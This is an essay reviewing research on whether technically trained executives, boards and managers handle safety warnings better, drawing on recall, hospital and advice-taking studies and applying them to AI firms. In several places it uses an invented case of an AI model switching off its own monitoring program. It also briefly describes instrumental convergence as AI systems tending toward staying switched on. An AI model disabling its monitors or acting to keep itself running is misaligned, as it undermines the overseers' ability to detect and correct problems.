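It is uncertain how far this applies to technical leaders. Inventors kept their patent advantage when Islam and Zein controlled for overconfidence, so they seem to bring useful knowledge as well as excess confidence. Frontier AI firms are innovative and compete hard, and overconfidence is most strongly linked to invention under those conditions. Their boards and investors could therefore have sound commercial reasons to want a leader who underestimates the chance of failure. It is a guess whether that leader would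 also underestimate the chance of an accident, because holding on to options shows optimism about a share price. Even that is in dispute. In *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek traced chief executives across firms and questioned whether the measure captures overconfidence at all.

### Three things called risk

Researchers who say a chief executive takes risks may mean that the firm spends heavily on research that could come to nothing, or that its profits or share returns are volatile. Safety decisions concern harm to outsiders, such as customers or the public, which very little of the research on chief executives' backgrounds measures. Counts of product recalls come closer to measuring it than R&D spending or volatility do.

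Recent studies of chief executives' degrees mostly measure volatility. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and Dissanayake (2025), in *Engineer CEOs and corporate risk taking*, found that Australian listed firms led by engineers had more volatile share returns and profits between 2015 and 2022. They traced this to borrowing and sales growth. Debt magnifies swings in profit at any firm, so the result may have little to do with engineering decisions. Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, found more volatile share returns at firms whose chief executives had private pilot's licenses, and also traced the volatility to debt, along with acquisitions. In China, Zhang and Xue (2023), in *The Impact of CEO Educational Background on Corporate Risk-Taking in China*, linked chief executives' education to less risk-taking, but they seem to have compared levels of education,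 not subjects.

Research spending and volatility don't reliably go together. *Is R&D Risky?* (Bromiley, Rau and Zhang, 2017) compared R&D as a share of sales with 11 measures of a firm's risk, such as swings in profits and disagreement among stock analysts. The data covered 2000 to 2012 and between 1,907 and 3,908 firms, depending on the measure. The paper tested for effects in both directions, within the same year and a year later. Of the 44 estimates, 11 were significantly positive, eight were significantly negative, and 25 were indistinguishable from zero. Most of these estimates followed the same firms over time. When Bromiley and colleagues also included differences between firms, they found many more positive links, so R&D may still help identify riskier firms. But their results cast doubt on treating R&D as risk-taking, as they say Barker and Mueller's paper and others did.

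One explanation is that failures average out. If a firm's projects are independent and equally large, the spread of its average result shrinks with the square root of their number, so a firm with 16 projects has a quarter of the spread of a firm with one. A firm with several technologies can also switch when one fails. And in a fast-changing business such as cell phones, the firm that does no research may face the most risk.

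Harm doesn't average out in this way, because safe projects don't undo the injuries caused by another. Suppose each project has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident. With one project, the firm's chance of an accident is 1%. With 16, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Expanding its research would therefore make this firm's profits steadier but an accident much more likely.

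Volatility also may not reflect a danger at all. A firm with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 97% chance of getting through three years without one, and its accounts for those years would look like a safe firm's. A disaster would reduce profits only to the extent that courts, regulators or angry customers penalized the firm. And volatility rises with good surprises as well as bad ones, so a company with an unexpectedly successful product looks riskier than a cigarette maker with steady earnings.

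R&D figures are no better for this purpose, because they don't show what the money was spent on. In the invented case of the model that switched off its own monitoring program, one chief executive might spend $20 million finding out why, and another might spend the same amount making the model more capable. Both sums could appear in the accounts as R&D, and the two firms would look equally bold by Barker and Mueller's measure.

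## Do firms with technical people at the top have better safety records?

Product recalls are the closest thing to a safety record available for hundreds of firms over many years. US regulators publish them, and they involve products that could hurt people. In studies of recalls, firms whose chief executives came from research have had about as many as other firms. Firms with operations experience in the top management team have had far fewer, though that evidence has problems. Both results are also hard to interpret, because a low count can mean that a firm makes safe products or that it doesn't disclose dangerous ones.

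### Researchers in charge of medical device firms

The most direct evidence on research expertise comes from a study of lobbying, *Corporate lobbying and product recalls* (Giannetti and Srinivasan, 2022). It examines whether firms that lobby the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, later have more recalls. The study covers 86 listed US device makers from 2005 to 2018, with 3,145 recalls over 696 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year). Firms had no recalls in 41% of firm-years, while Stryker alone had 488 over the whole period.

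Giannetti and Srinivasan also noted which chief executives had held jobs with words such as "research" or "technology" in the title. Such executives led firms in 14% of firm-years, or about 100. Giannetti and Srinivasan expected them to be bad for safety, arguing that people trained in research put sophistication ahead of safety because they want a reputation among other researchers and earn it by building ambitious, sophisticated products. If so, a firm's safety efforts should prevent fewer recalls under these executives than under others. As a sign of those efforts, Giannetti and Srinivasan used certification to ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers. Firms were certified in 57% of firm-years.

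The number of recalls can't fall below zero, so researchers usually assume that a leader's background multiplies the expected number instead of adding to it. In simplified form, the equation here was

ln(expected recalls) = a + b₁ × certificate + b₂ × research + b₃ × certificate × research + controls

where ln is the natural logarithm, and "certificate" and "research" are each 1 or 0. To turn a coefficient b into a percentage, one reverses the logarithm:

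percentage change in recalls = 100 × (eᵇ − 1), with e ≈ 2.718

The coefficient on the certificate, b₁, was −0.34. Since e to the power −0.34 is 0.71, the certificate went with 29% fewer recalls at firms whose chiefs came from neither research nor marketing and whose new devices all resembled existing ones. If research chiefs offset some of this benefit, as predicted, b₃ would be positive. It was −0.36, which would increase the benefit to 50% fewer recalls. But its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, was 0.38. Plausible values lie within about two standard errors, so they run from −1.1 to 0.4. Under research chiefs, the certificate could therefore work far better or not at all, so the data support neither the prediction nor its opposite.

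The simpler estimate, which leaves the certificate out of the equation, is more useful here. The coefficient on having a research chief was −0.08, or 8% fewer recalls, with a standard error of 0.17. The plausible range is from 34% fewer recalls to 29% more. There is no sign that research chiefs run safer or more dangerous device firms, but the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

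Two results that got little attention in the paper are less favorable to researchers. Firms with research chiefs were less likely to hold the quality certificate (coefficient −4.22, standard error 1.77). The conversion above doesn't apply to this coefficient, because it comes from a different kind of equation, for yes-or-no outcomes. The result deserves only modest weight, because the simple correlation between research chiefs and certificates was −0.04, and the strong link appears only after adjusting for about 20 other factors. If the missing certificates had done much harm, these firms should also have had more recalls overall, and they didn't.

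Giannetti and Srinivasan also studied the rest of the top team, using an index of research executives' power based on their number, pay, rank and responsibilities. Among firms without the certificate, each extra unit on the index was associated with 16% more recalls (a coefficient of 0.15). Among firms with it, the estimate was about 2%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Merely having a chief scientific officer made no significant difference. Powerful research departments may push difficult products through, or firms with difficult products may need powerful research departments. They controlled for R&D spending and the number of new devices, but not for how hard the devices were to make.

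Chief executives from marketing did better than those from research. The certificate was associated with 61% fewer recalls under chief executives from marketing and 29% fewer under others. Without the certificate, those from marketing had no detectable advantage. Giannetti and Srinivasan think marketers protect the brand and the customers. That is reasonable, but wanting to protect a brand is also a motive to avoid announcing a recall.

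The approval process may matter more than any of these backgrounds. In the United States, a device that closely resembles an existing one can usually reach the market without rigorous testing, while a radically new device needs evidence from clinical trials. Other things equal, a firm that introduced only radical devices had about 64% fewer recalls than a firm that introduced only familiar ones, although new devices might be expected to fail more often. Giannetti and Srinivasan attribute the difference to the testing, which fits the view that rules influence safety more than leaders do.

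### People who have run operations

Operations expertise has a better record. *The Impact of Executives with Supply Chain Management and Operations Management Experience*, a doctoral dissertation (Paraskevas, 2017), covered 485 listed manufacturers from 2006 to 2012. Paraskevas checked whether anyone in the top management team had ever worked in operations or in supply chain management (coordinating suppliers, factories and deliveries). The recall data came from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys, furniture and electronics.

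Firms with this experience had about 57% fewer recalls in the following year than similar firms without it (the coefficient was −0.851, and e^−0.851 ≈ 0.43). Paraskevas's explanation is that such executives know where quality checks fail, how to trace a fault to a supplier, and what to ask when the team makes its plans.

The comparison is of limited use because 83% of firm-years had at least one executive from operations. The other 17%, about 450 firm-years, had more recalls, but manufacturers with nobody from operations in the top team may be unusual in other ways. A team with one former factory manager counts the same as a team with six, so the study can't show whether more expertise would help. It also doesn't show whether the chief executive needs that expertise.

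The study has two further problems. Paraskevas drew on all branches of manufacturing, including drugs, food and cars, but other regulators handle most recalls of those products. A drug company could therefore have a perfect record in these data even if its drugs harmed people. Paraskevas also tested whether the firms that appoint operations people differ from the others, and found no sign that this affected the result. But the test predicted appointments from factors already in the main equation, such as size and past recalls, so it could do little to account for reasons for hiring that nobody had measured.

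The claim that these firms also recalled products faster is shakier. It rests on 158 recalls, and the dissertation's figures are inconsistent. The coefficient on time to recall is −0.070 in the text, or about 7% less time, but −0.00446 in the results table, or 0.4% less, which would be trivial. The coefficient for the extra speed of recalls made before anyone was hurt is −0.212 in the text and −0.0181 in the table. Time to recall was also counted from when the product went on sale, so a firm could look fast because its product broke early. The journal version, *Supply chain and operations management on the TMT* (Paraskevas, Steven and Corsi, 2023), mentions "recall propensity" but not speed in its subtitle, which may mean that the speed result was dropped.

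A study by another team supports the main result. In *Supply chain in the C-suite*, Körber and Cotta (2021) looked at 126 firms that sold consumer products between 2010 and 2017. Firms whose top team included a chief supply chain officer, an executive responsible for the whole supply chain, had an estimated 53% fewer recalls (coefficient −0.756), or about two fewer over eight years for the average firm in the sample. Past recalls did not predict the appointment of such an officer, which is some evidence against the idea that firms appoint one in response to a run of recalls.

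But only 23 of the 126 firms ever had such an officer, and Körber and Cotta included only firms that had at least one recall in the period, so a firm whose supply chain chief prevented every recall would be missing. The estimated effect also varied greatly with firm size. Taken literally, their equation implies 63% fewer recalls at a firm with $20 billion in annual sales and 46% more at a firm with $1 billion, with the effect changing from harmful to beneficial at about $2.3 billion. Supply chain officers seem unlikely to make smaller firms more dangerous. Perhaps smaller firms create the post only when their supply chains are already in trouble.

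| Study | Who is at the top | Coefficient | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannetti and Srinivasan | Chief executive from research | −0.08 | 8% fewer (not significant) |
| Giannetti and Srinivasan | More powerful research executives, per unit | 0.15 | 16% more |
| Paraskevas | Anyone with operations experience | −0.851 | 57% fewer |
| Körber and Cotta | Chief supply chain officer | −0.756 | 53% fewer |
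| Körber and Cotta | Chief operating officer | −0.158 | 15% fewer (not significant) |

The difference between the last two rows is surprising. Chief operating officers presumably know a lot about operations, and 40% of firm-years had one, yet Körber and Cotta found no significant link with recalls. A supply chain officer's job includes watching quality from the supplier to the customer, while a chief operating officer has many other responsibilities. Having a senior person whose job is to catch defects may therefore matter more than what senior people know. If so, an AI firm might gain more from a head of safety with real authority than from a scientist as chief executive, though this is an inference from research on toys and furniture.

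The table also doesn't show that operations people are safer leaders than researchers. The studies cover different products under different regulators, and the clearest null result is for chief executives, while the large effects are for other members of the team. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of expertise at the same firms.

### Doctors in charge of hospitals

Hospitals offer another way to compare experts with general managers, because some are run by physicians and others by managers. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) found that, among the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart care, those run by physicians ranked higher. *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?* (Tasi, Keswani and Bozic, 2019) also found higher quality ratings at large US hospitals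 run by physicians, but no difference in financial performance.

These findings come from a single point in time, and Goodall acknowledged that they can't show that physicians make better leaders. Some of the most famous American hospitals, such as the Mayo Clinic, have long appointed doctors to lead them, so the matching problem arises here too. The rankings also drew partly on hospitals' reputations among doctors, who may think well of a hospital that a respected colleague runs.

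*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) followed chief executives of English public hospitals over time and found little evidence that which individual was in charge affected a wide range of measures, including clinical outcomes. If chief executives of any kind make little difference there, their medical training can't make much either. This need not contradict the American results, since chief executives of English public hospitals have to meet government targets and budgets and probably have less discretion. But it means the case for physician leaders rests mainly on comparisons between hospitals that differ in many other ways.

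### Pay, ownership and time in office

Several things about chief executives unrelated to expertise also predict recalls, including how they are paid. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that firms had more recalls when stock options made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay. According to Gilroy's (2015) summary of the same title, the sample was 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies between 2004 and 2011, and the researchers compared two years of pay with recalls in the following year.

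An option gains value when the share price rises, and its holder can leave it unused when the price falls. Suppose an option lets a chief executive buy shares at $100, and a rushed launch is equally likely to move the price to $130 or to $70. Shareholders gain nothing on average, but the chief executive gains an average of $15 per option, because each option earns $30 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Wowak and colleagues suggest that people with such incentives favor speed over thoroughness, which leads to mistakes in design and production.

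The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in office longer and nearly absent for founders. The researchers think founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. A scientist who runs a firm has often founded it, so any safety advantage scientists have over businesspeople could come mostly from being founders rather than from scientific expertise.

A chief executive's ownership stake seems to affect how quickly a firm admits a problem. Darby, Ketchen and colleagues (2023), in *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, studied 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device firms between 2002 and 2015. The more of the firm the chief executive owned, the longer the firm took to recall a faulty device, especially when the defect was severe. Gies College of Business' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* (2023) puts the delay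 at 26 days for a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned. It adds that firms, not the FDA, usually decide when to start a recall.

The delays also hurt shareholders, since waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price attributable to the recall. A purely selfish chief executive who knew this would have acted sooner, so some may have been hoping that the problem would turn out to be minor. They may also have avoided such losses on other occasions, when a defect never became public and so never entered the data.

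Ownership has also been linked to better safety. Smith School of Business' *Product-Harm Management, Before the Harm* describes a study by Kashmiri and Brower, who tracked 116 large US firms for six years. Those whose managers or founding families owned more of the company put more emphasis on product quality and had fewer product-harm crises. Both findings can be true, because an owner has more to lose from a dangerous product, which is a reason to prevent defects, and from announcing a defect, which is a reason to delay the announcement. But some of the difference could also come from crises that owners kept quiet. This matters for AI firms because some of their leaders hold large stakes.

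Time in office also has a large effect. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) examined 584 voluntary recalls from 1992 to 2016 at 125 firms, which appointed 307 new chief executives in that period. Indiana University's *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021) reports that recalls were 77% more likely in about the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers attribute this to newcomers being able to blame the previous chief executive. The pattern was stronger when the predecessor had left under poor circumstances and so was easier to blame. The researchers had no data on whether any chief executive shifted blame consciously.

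An effect of this size could easily distort a study of expertise. Suppose an engineer takes over a toy company from a salesperson who had led it for ten years. On these figures, the company's recalls would probably rise for three years even if both leaders handled safety identically. A researcher who compared the years just before and after the change could wrongly conclude that engineers are careless. Giannetti and Srinivasan controlled for tenure, but Paraskevas's equation did not.

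### A defect or an honest answer?

A recall happens only if a product has a defect, someone finds it, and the firm or a regulator decides to act. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, points out that a recall can signal low quality, but can also be an act of social responsibility or a disclosure of bad news. Körber and Cotta mention two very different cases that each count as one recall. Target recalled 500,000 toy cars with detachable wheels before any child was known to have choked on one. Mattel recalled 4.7 million infant sleepers after more than 30 deaths over a decade, which are believed to have resulted from a design flaw.

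The number of recalls is roughly

recalls = dangerous defects × share found × share announced

and a leader could change any of the three terms. In the invented firms below, the second has a technical chief executive who prevents a quarter of the defects and finds more of those that remain. The third is like the first except that it announces only half of what it finds.

| | Defects | Found | Announced | Recalls | Defects left on the market |
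|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 20 | 60% | All | 12 | 8 |
| Firm with a careful expert | 15 | 80% | All | 12 | 3 |
| Secretive firm | 20 | 60% | Half | 6 | 14 |

In a regression on recalls, the expert would appear to have made no difference, although customers face less than half the danger, and the secretive firm would appear to be the safest of the three. A null result like Giannetti and Srinivasan's could arise this way, though research chiefs may also be no different from anyone else.

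The operations results are open to the same doubt. Firms led by people who have run factories might have fewer recalls because those leaders prevent defects, or because they have learned to protect delivery schedules above all else and so announce fewer of the defects they find. Evidence that these leaders act faster would count against the second explanation, but Paraskevas's figures on speed are unclear. Both operations studies also drew on the consumer products industry, where Mayo and colleagues think loose regulation lets firms manipulate the timing of recalls.

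The tenure result suggests that the share of defects announced does vary. Many of the products on sale in a new chief executive's first year were designed under the previous one, so they are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous when the new one arrived. A new chief executive may also look harder for problems, though.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity in several ways. Astvansh and colleagues distinguish voluntary recalls, which depend on managers' willingness to disclose bad news, from involuntary ones, where a regulator leaves the firm little choice. Researchers can also take severity into account. Giannetti and Srinivasan got the same results after removing the least harmful recalls, and Paraskevas found a negative link with both the number of recalls and the number of units recalled. But *Resource Gaps and Resource Orchestration Shortfalls in Supply Chain Management* (Ketchen,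 Wowak and Craighead, 2014) identifies four types of recall that reflect different failings inside a firm, and most studies still add them all together. According to Astvansh and colleagues, no one has combined the studies in a meta-analysis.

A better measure would start when the firm learns of the danger. The FDA requires firms to report the date they became aware of a defect, and the firms it regulates take about 90 days on average from then to start a recall. That delay reflects how leaders respond to an internal warning much more closely than a count of recalls does, though it leaves out warnings that never led to a recall, including false alarms. Comparing the delays under technical and non-technical chief executives would at least show which group acts sooner once the firm knows something is wrong, but none of these studies did so.

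## Does knowing the subject make a leader more willing to hear a warning?

Between the day a firm learns of a danger and the day it does something about it, a warning has to get through four steps. Someone voices it, and the leader then has to understand it, believe it and act on it. Psychologists and management researchers have studied these steps, though rarely with technical leaders and hardly ever with warnings about safety. The chance that a serious warning leads to action is

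P(action) = P(voiced) × P(understood) × P(believed) × P(acted on)

where each probability assumes that the warning got through the steps before it. Expertise could help at one step and hinder at another. Suppose an expert chief executive understands 90% of the serious warnings that arrive, compared with 60% for a non-expert, but believes only 50% of those, compared with 80%. The expert then understands and believes 45% of them and the non-expert 48%, so the extra knowledge has gained the firm nothing.

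Chief executives have power as well as knowledge. Scientists who run companies may brush off a junior tester because they know more or because they are in charge, and a study that doesn't separate the two can't show which.

### Speaking up

The best evidence that competence makes leaders more willing to hear a warning comes from research on managers who doubt their own competence. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managerial self-efficacy, a manager's confidence in being able to do the job. In a field study at an oil and gas company, managers with low self-efficacy asked their staff for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, participants who were led to doubt their competence as managers asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up, and made less use of the employee's proposals. Fast and colleagues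 traced this to defensiveness, since a suggestion from a subordinate can feel like proof that the manager isn't up to the job.

This could easily happen at an AI firm. A chief executive from finance could often feel inadequate among machine learning researchers, and could mostly avoid that feeling by not asking questions. The experimenters created the doubt themselves, so the result can't be explained only by weak managers attracting quiet staff.

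But the doubt was about managing. An expert researcher who has never run anything may have much less managerial self-efficacy than an experienced executive who can't read a test report. Self-efficacy is also a belief, so an incompetent manager who doesn't know it would score well on this measure. The finding supports expert leaders only to the extent that knowing the technology makes people feel confident about managing it.

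Power seems to have the opposite effect on staff. Tost, Gino and Larrick found in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. In the first of their three studies, described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*, 106 students formed 20 teams for a simulated expedition up Mount Everest. Deciding as a group whether to keep climbing resembles a release meeting more than most laboratory tasks do, although 20 teams is a small sample. The effect appeared only when the talkative person was the team's formal leader, because the others then gave way. Every chief executive is a formal leader, so the danger exists whether they are a scientist or a financier.

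### Understanding what the tester means

Goodall's study of hospitals found that those run by physicians ranked higher. In *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012), Goodall argues more generally that organizations perform better under people who deeply understand the core business, and that being a capable general manager is not enough. An expert leader in this sense has technical knowledge, high ability in the core activity, long experience in the industry, and leadership skills.

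The theory is about performance in general, so applying it to warnings is an inference. Goodall and Pogrebna (2014), in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, found strong support for it among Formula One teams, where success means winning races. Mighten (2020), in a doctoral thesis on the theory, notes that few studies report evidence for it.

Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, suggest how expertise might work further down the hierarchy. In their model, a worker and a supervisor each choose how to act, and each pays a cost for it. An inexpert supervisor can see what the worker does but has little idea why. Each of them then stops at the point where

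own gain from doing a little more = own cost of doing a little more

The supervisor and the worker each ignore the benefit to the other, so together they do too little. An expert supervisor understands the work and the worker well enough to get both people to do what is best for the pair.

In an invented example, a tester could rerun a suspicious test for three units of effort, and the rerun is worth two units to the tester and four to the boss. The tester won't do it unprompted, although its total value of six units exceeds the effort. A boss who understands what the rerun could show might offer the tester time off worth two units, which would leave both better off. A boss who doesn't understand this would notice only that the tester's report was late.

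Artz and colleagues could not test this model directly, but they found that workers are more satisfied with their jobs under bosses who know the work. In a British survey of about 1,600 workers in 2000, those who said it was very true that their boss could do their job scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction than those who said it was not true at all. Among roughly 27,000 young American workers surveyed between 1979 and 1988, each extra point for the boss's competence went with about 0.3 points more job satisfaction, both on four-point scales. For workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, the difference was 0.12 points.

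All these supervisors had authority over the workers who rated them, so the surveys come closer than most research to comparing people who differ in competence but not in power. However, cheerful workers may rate everything highly, including their bosses. It is reassuring that adjusting for how friendly workers found their colleagues reduced the American figure only to 0.24. But Artz and colleagues calculate that pay would have to change by about 150% to make up for a boss one standard deviation less competent. An effect that large is hard to believe, and suggests that some workers call a boss competent because they like the boss.

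Job satisfaction also doesn't show whether employees speak up or are understood. A satisfied tester might raise more concerns because the boss can follow them, or fewer because work is pleasant and nobody wants an argument. And a supervisor sees the work every day, whereas a chief executive usually gets a summary.

According to a well-known argument, deep knowledge can get in the way of understanding. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, introduced the term "cognitive entrenchment" for the loss of flexible thinking that can come with deep experience in one field. Experts organize what they know into stable mental models that let them recognize familiar problems quickly, but this stability is a handicap when a problem only looks familiar. For example, Frensch and Sternberg (1989) found that changing the basic rules of bridge hurt expert players more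 than novices.

Dane's paper is theoretical and has no new data. Dane does not claim that every expert becomes entrenched, and expects less entrenchment in fields that change quickly and among experts who also spend time on things outside their field. AI changes quickly, so its experts may be less at risk. But someone can keep up with new training methods and still assume that a program that switches off its monitor must have a bug.

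The kind of expertise matters here too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risks. Perhaps learning the concepts made people more concerned, or perhaps people who were already concerned read about them. Either way, a leader can be an expert on building AI models and still not recognize the pattern that troubles a safety tester.

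### Believing it

Psychologists usually measure how much people believe advice by how far it moves them. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a chief executive puts the chance that a flaw is dangerous at 2%, a tester says 30%, and the chief executive moves to 9%, the estimate has moved 7 of the 28 points toward the tester's, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a weight of one means adopting it fully.

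In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) tested whether power lowers the weight people give to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars, then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Those who wrote about having power gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no better than anyone else's. In a similar experiment with 126 students who estimated university tuition, the weights were 0.19 with power and 0.25 without.

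These experiments separate the effect of power from that of expertise, because See and colleagues assigned people at random and the groups were equally accurate at the start. Power alone makes people discount advice. That is a reason to worry about chief executives in general, but it isn't evidence against technical ones in particular.

The effect of power is fairly small. In the example above, a weight of 0.19 moves the chief executive's estimate to about 7% instead of 9%. Simply averaging the two opinions would give 16%, so most of the gap comes from the ordinary habit of discounting other people's opinions, which people without power share. The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. In the tuition experiment, final estimates were off by an average of $10,015 with power and $8,748 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). See and colleagues also surveyed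 208 people about to enter business school and asked their coworkers how open they were to advice. People who reported having more power at work scored slightly lower, but the simple correlation was only −0.09. It became significant only after adjusting for gender, time spent working together, and coworkers' ratings of the person as a leader.

Giving advice little weight can also be correct. If the errors of a leader and an adviser are independent, and neither errs in a particular direction on average, the most accurate combination uses

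best weight on advice = L² / (L² + A²)

where L is the typical size of the leader's errors and A that of the adviser's. Two equally good judges should split the difference. If the leader's errors are half as large, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, which is about what See and colleagues' powerful participants gave. A real expert could therefore be right to give a junior tester's opinion a weight that would be foolish in anyone else. But L and A have to refer to the question at hand. A chief executive may know far more than the tester about AI and much less about the 200 test runs that the tester has just read.

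A leader who discounted advice sensibly would at least discount an expert's advice less than an average person's. In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) asked 199 students to estimate people's weight from photographs with the help of an adviser. They described the adviser as either among the top 5% of earlier participants or average. Students who had first written about lacking power completely ignored a top adviser in 7% of their judgments and an average one in 31%. Those who had written about having power ignored a top adviser in 56% and an average one in 53%. The students who had written about having power also felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert, and the more competitive they felt, the more confident they were.

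In another experiment, 202 adults all wrote about having power. Those who expected to compete with a top adviser ignored the advice in 39% of judgments, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate. If the same is true of executives, hiring better testers won't help much when the chief executive sees them as rivals. A chief executive who is a scientist might be especially likely to see other scientists that way, though nobody in these experiments was an expert deciding within their own field.

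Both papers by Tost and colleagues call for caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote them. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard University revoked her tenure in May 2025. The university began investigating in 2023, after a blog called Data Colada raised concerns about her work. Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The blog's original accusations concerned four other papers. Many Co-Authors, a project that invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to say where the data in their joint papers came from, publishes their answers without vetting them.

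The size of the effects is another reason for caution. In one of the 2012 experiments, with 132 students, the average weight on advice was 0.14 with power and 0.63 without. That gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly three times the gap in See and colleagues' coin experiment, though the two experiments used much the same writing exercise. See and colleagues' paper, which did not involve Gino, is the safer guide to the size of power's effect. The finding that powerful people ignore experts as much as novices needs independent confirmation.

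Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, tried to make people feel like experts, which none of these earlier experiments did. Their "earned dogmatism" hypothesis is that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic, so people who feel expert become more closed-minded. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes an experiment in which 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge. The easy test was meant to make people feel knowledgeable, and the researchers report that feeling expert made people less open to other views. With about 25 people in each group, a difference must exceed half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the experiment would probably have missed a small effect, and any estimate is imprecise.

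Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)* (Calin-Jageman, 2018) found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. Even a strong effect would be weak evidence about real knowledge, because people who pass an easy quiz know no more than people who fail a hard one. The experiments separate the feeling of expertise from both power and actual expertise.

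*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* describes a simple way to reduce this feeling, which is to ask people to explain in detail how something works so that they discover gaps in their understanding. As the title indicates, they then listen to experts more. A board could try this by asking a chief executive to explain, step by step, why the model switched off its monitor. A leader with real expertise might explain it well and become more confident.

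Fast and colleagues found that confident managers were the ones who listened. This may be compatible with the seemingly opposite results of See and colleagues, because Fast and colleagues studied confidence in being fit for the job, while See and colleagues studied confidence in a particular answer. The best listener may be someone who feels secure in the job but unsure about the three strange runs. Technical expertise probably raises both kinds of confidence, which is one reason to expect no simple link between expertise and listening.

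### Judging how bad it could be

A leader who accepts the tester's account still has to decide how dangerous the problem is. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked 15 professional risk assessors and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Lay people gave more weight to whether a technology could cause a catastrophe.

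If AI experts judge this way, they might take too little notice of an accident that has never happened, because it adds nothing to the annual statistics. Or they might be better at dismissing dangers that only sound frightening. The research supports neither conclusion firmly. The sample included only 15 experts, and hardly any of them could have been an expert on more than a few of the 30 items, which ranged from surgery to bicycles. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine such comparisons and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. One problem with these comparisons was that the experts often differed from the lay people in other ways that affect how people see risk, such as gender and education.

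A more recent survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that in 2024, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 US adults. The experts' knowledge may explain this gap, but people who expect a technology to do harm are also less likely to make a career in it.

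Where experts work also seems to matter. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government. Since all of them were toxicologists, technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The job may have shaped their views, or people with relaxed views may have chosen industry. Either explanation would suggest that a scientist who runs an AI firm sees less danger than an equally qualified outsider.

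### Acting on it

Much less is known about the last step, acting on the warning, because a laboratory task usually ends when the participant types a final number. In the experiments by Tost and colleagues, participants earned an extra dollar for each close estimate, so taking good advice could only benefit them. A chief executive who accepts a warning may lose three weeks and the lead over a competitor, while one who ignores it will often lose nothing, since the harm most warnings describe never happens. Under those conditions, a leader may understand and believe a warning but still not act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, for instance, engineers explained their worry to managers, and the launch went ahead.

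The laboratory tasks also remove most of what an expert could contribute. Participants see one number from a stranger, without reasons, and can't ask a question or order another test. The coins in a jar have a definite value, whereas nobody in the release meeting knows whether three odd runs out of 200 are a sign of danger. A chief executive with the right training could ask how the tester set up the runs, spot a flaw in the test, or propose one that would settle the matter in two days. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a leader's first reaction to a warning than of the decision after a week of argument.

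Expertise can also make it easier to act on a warning, since an expert may know a quick fix that avoids a delay. But the firm may then never find out what went wrong.

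## What happens when a board is full of experts?

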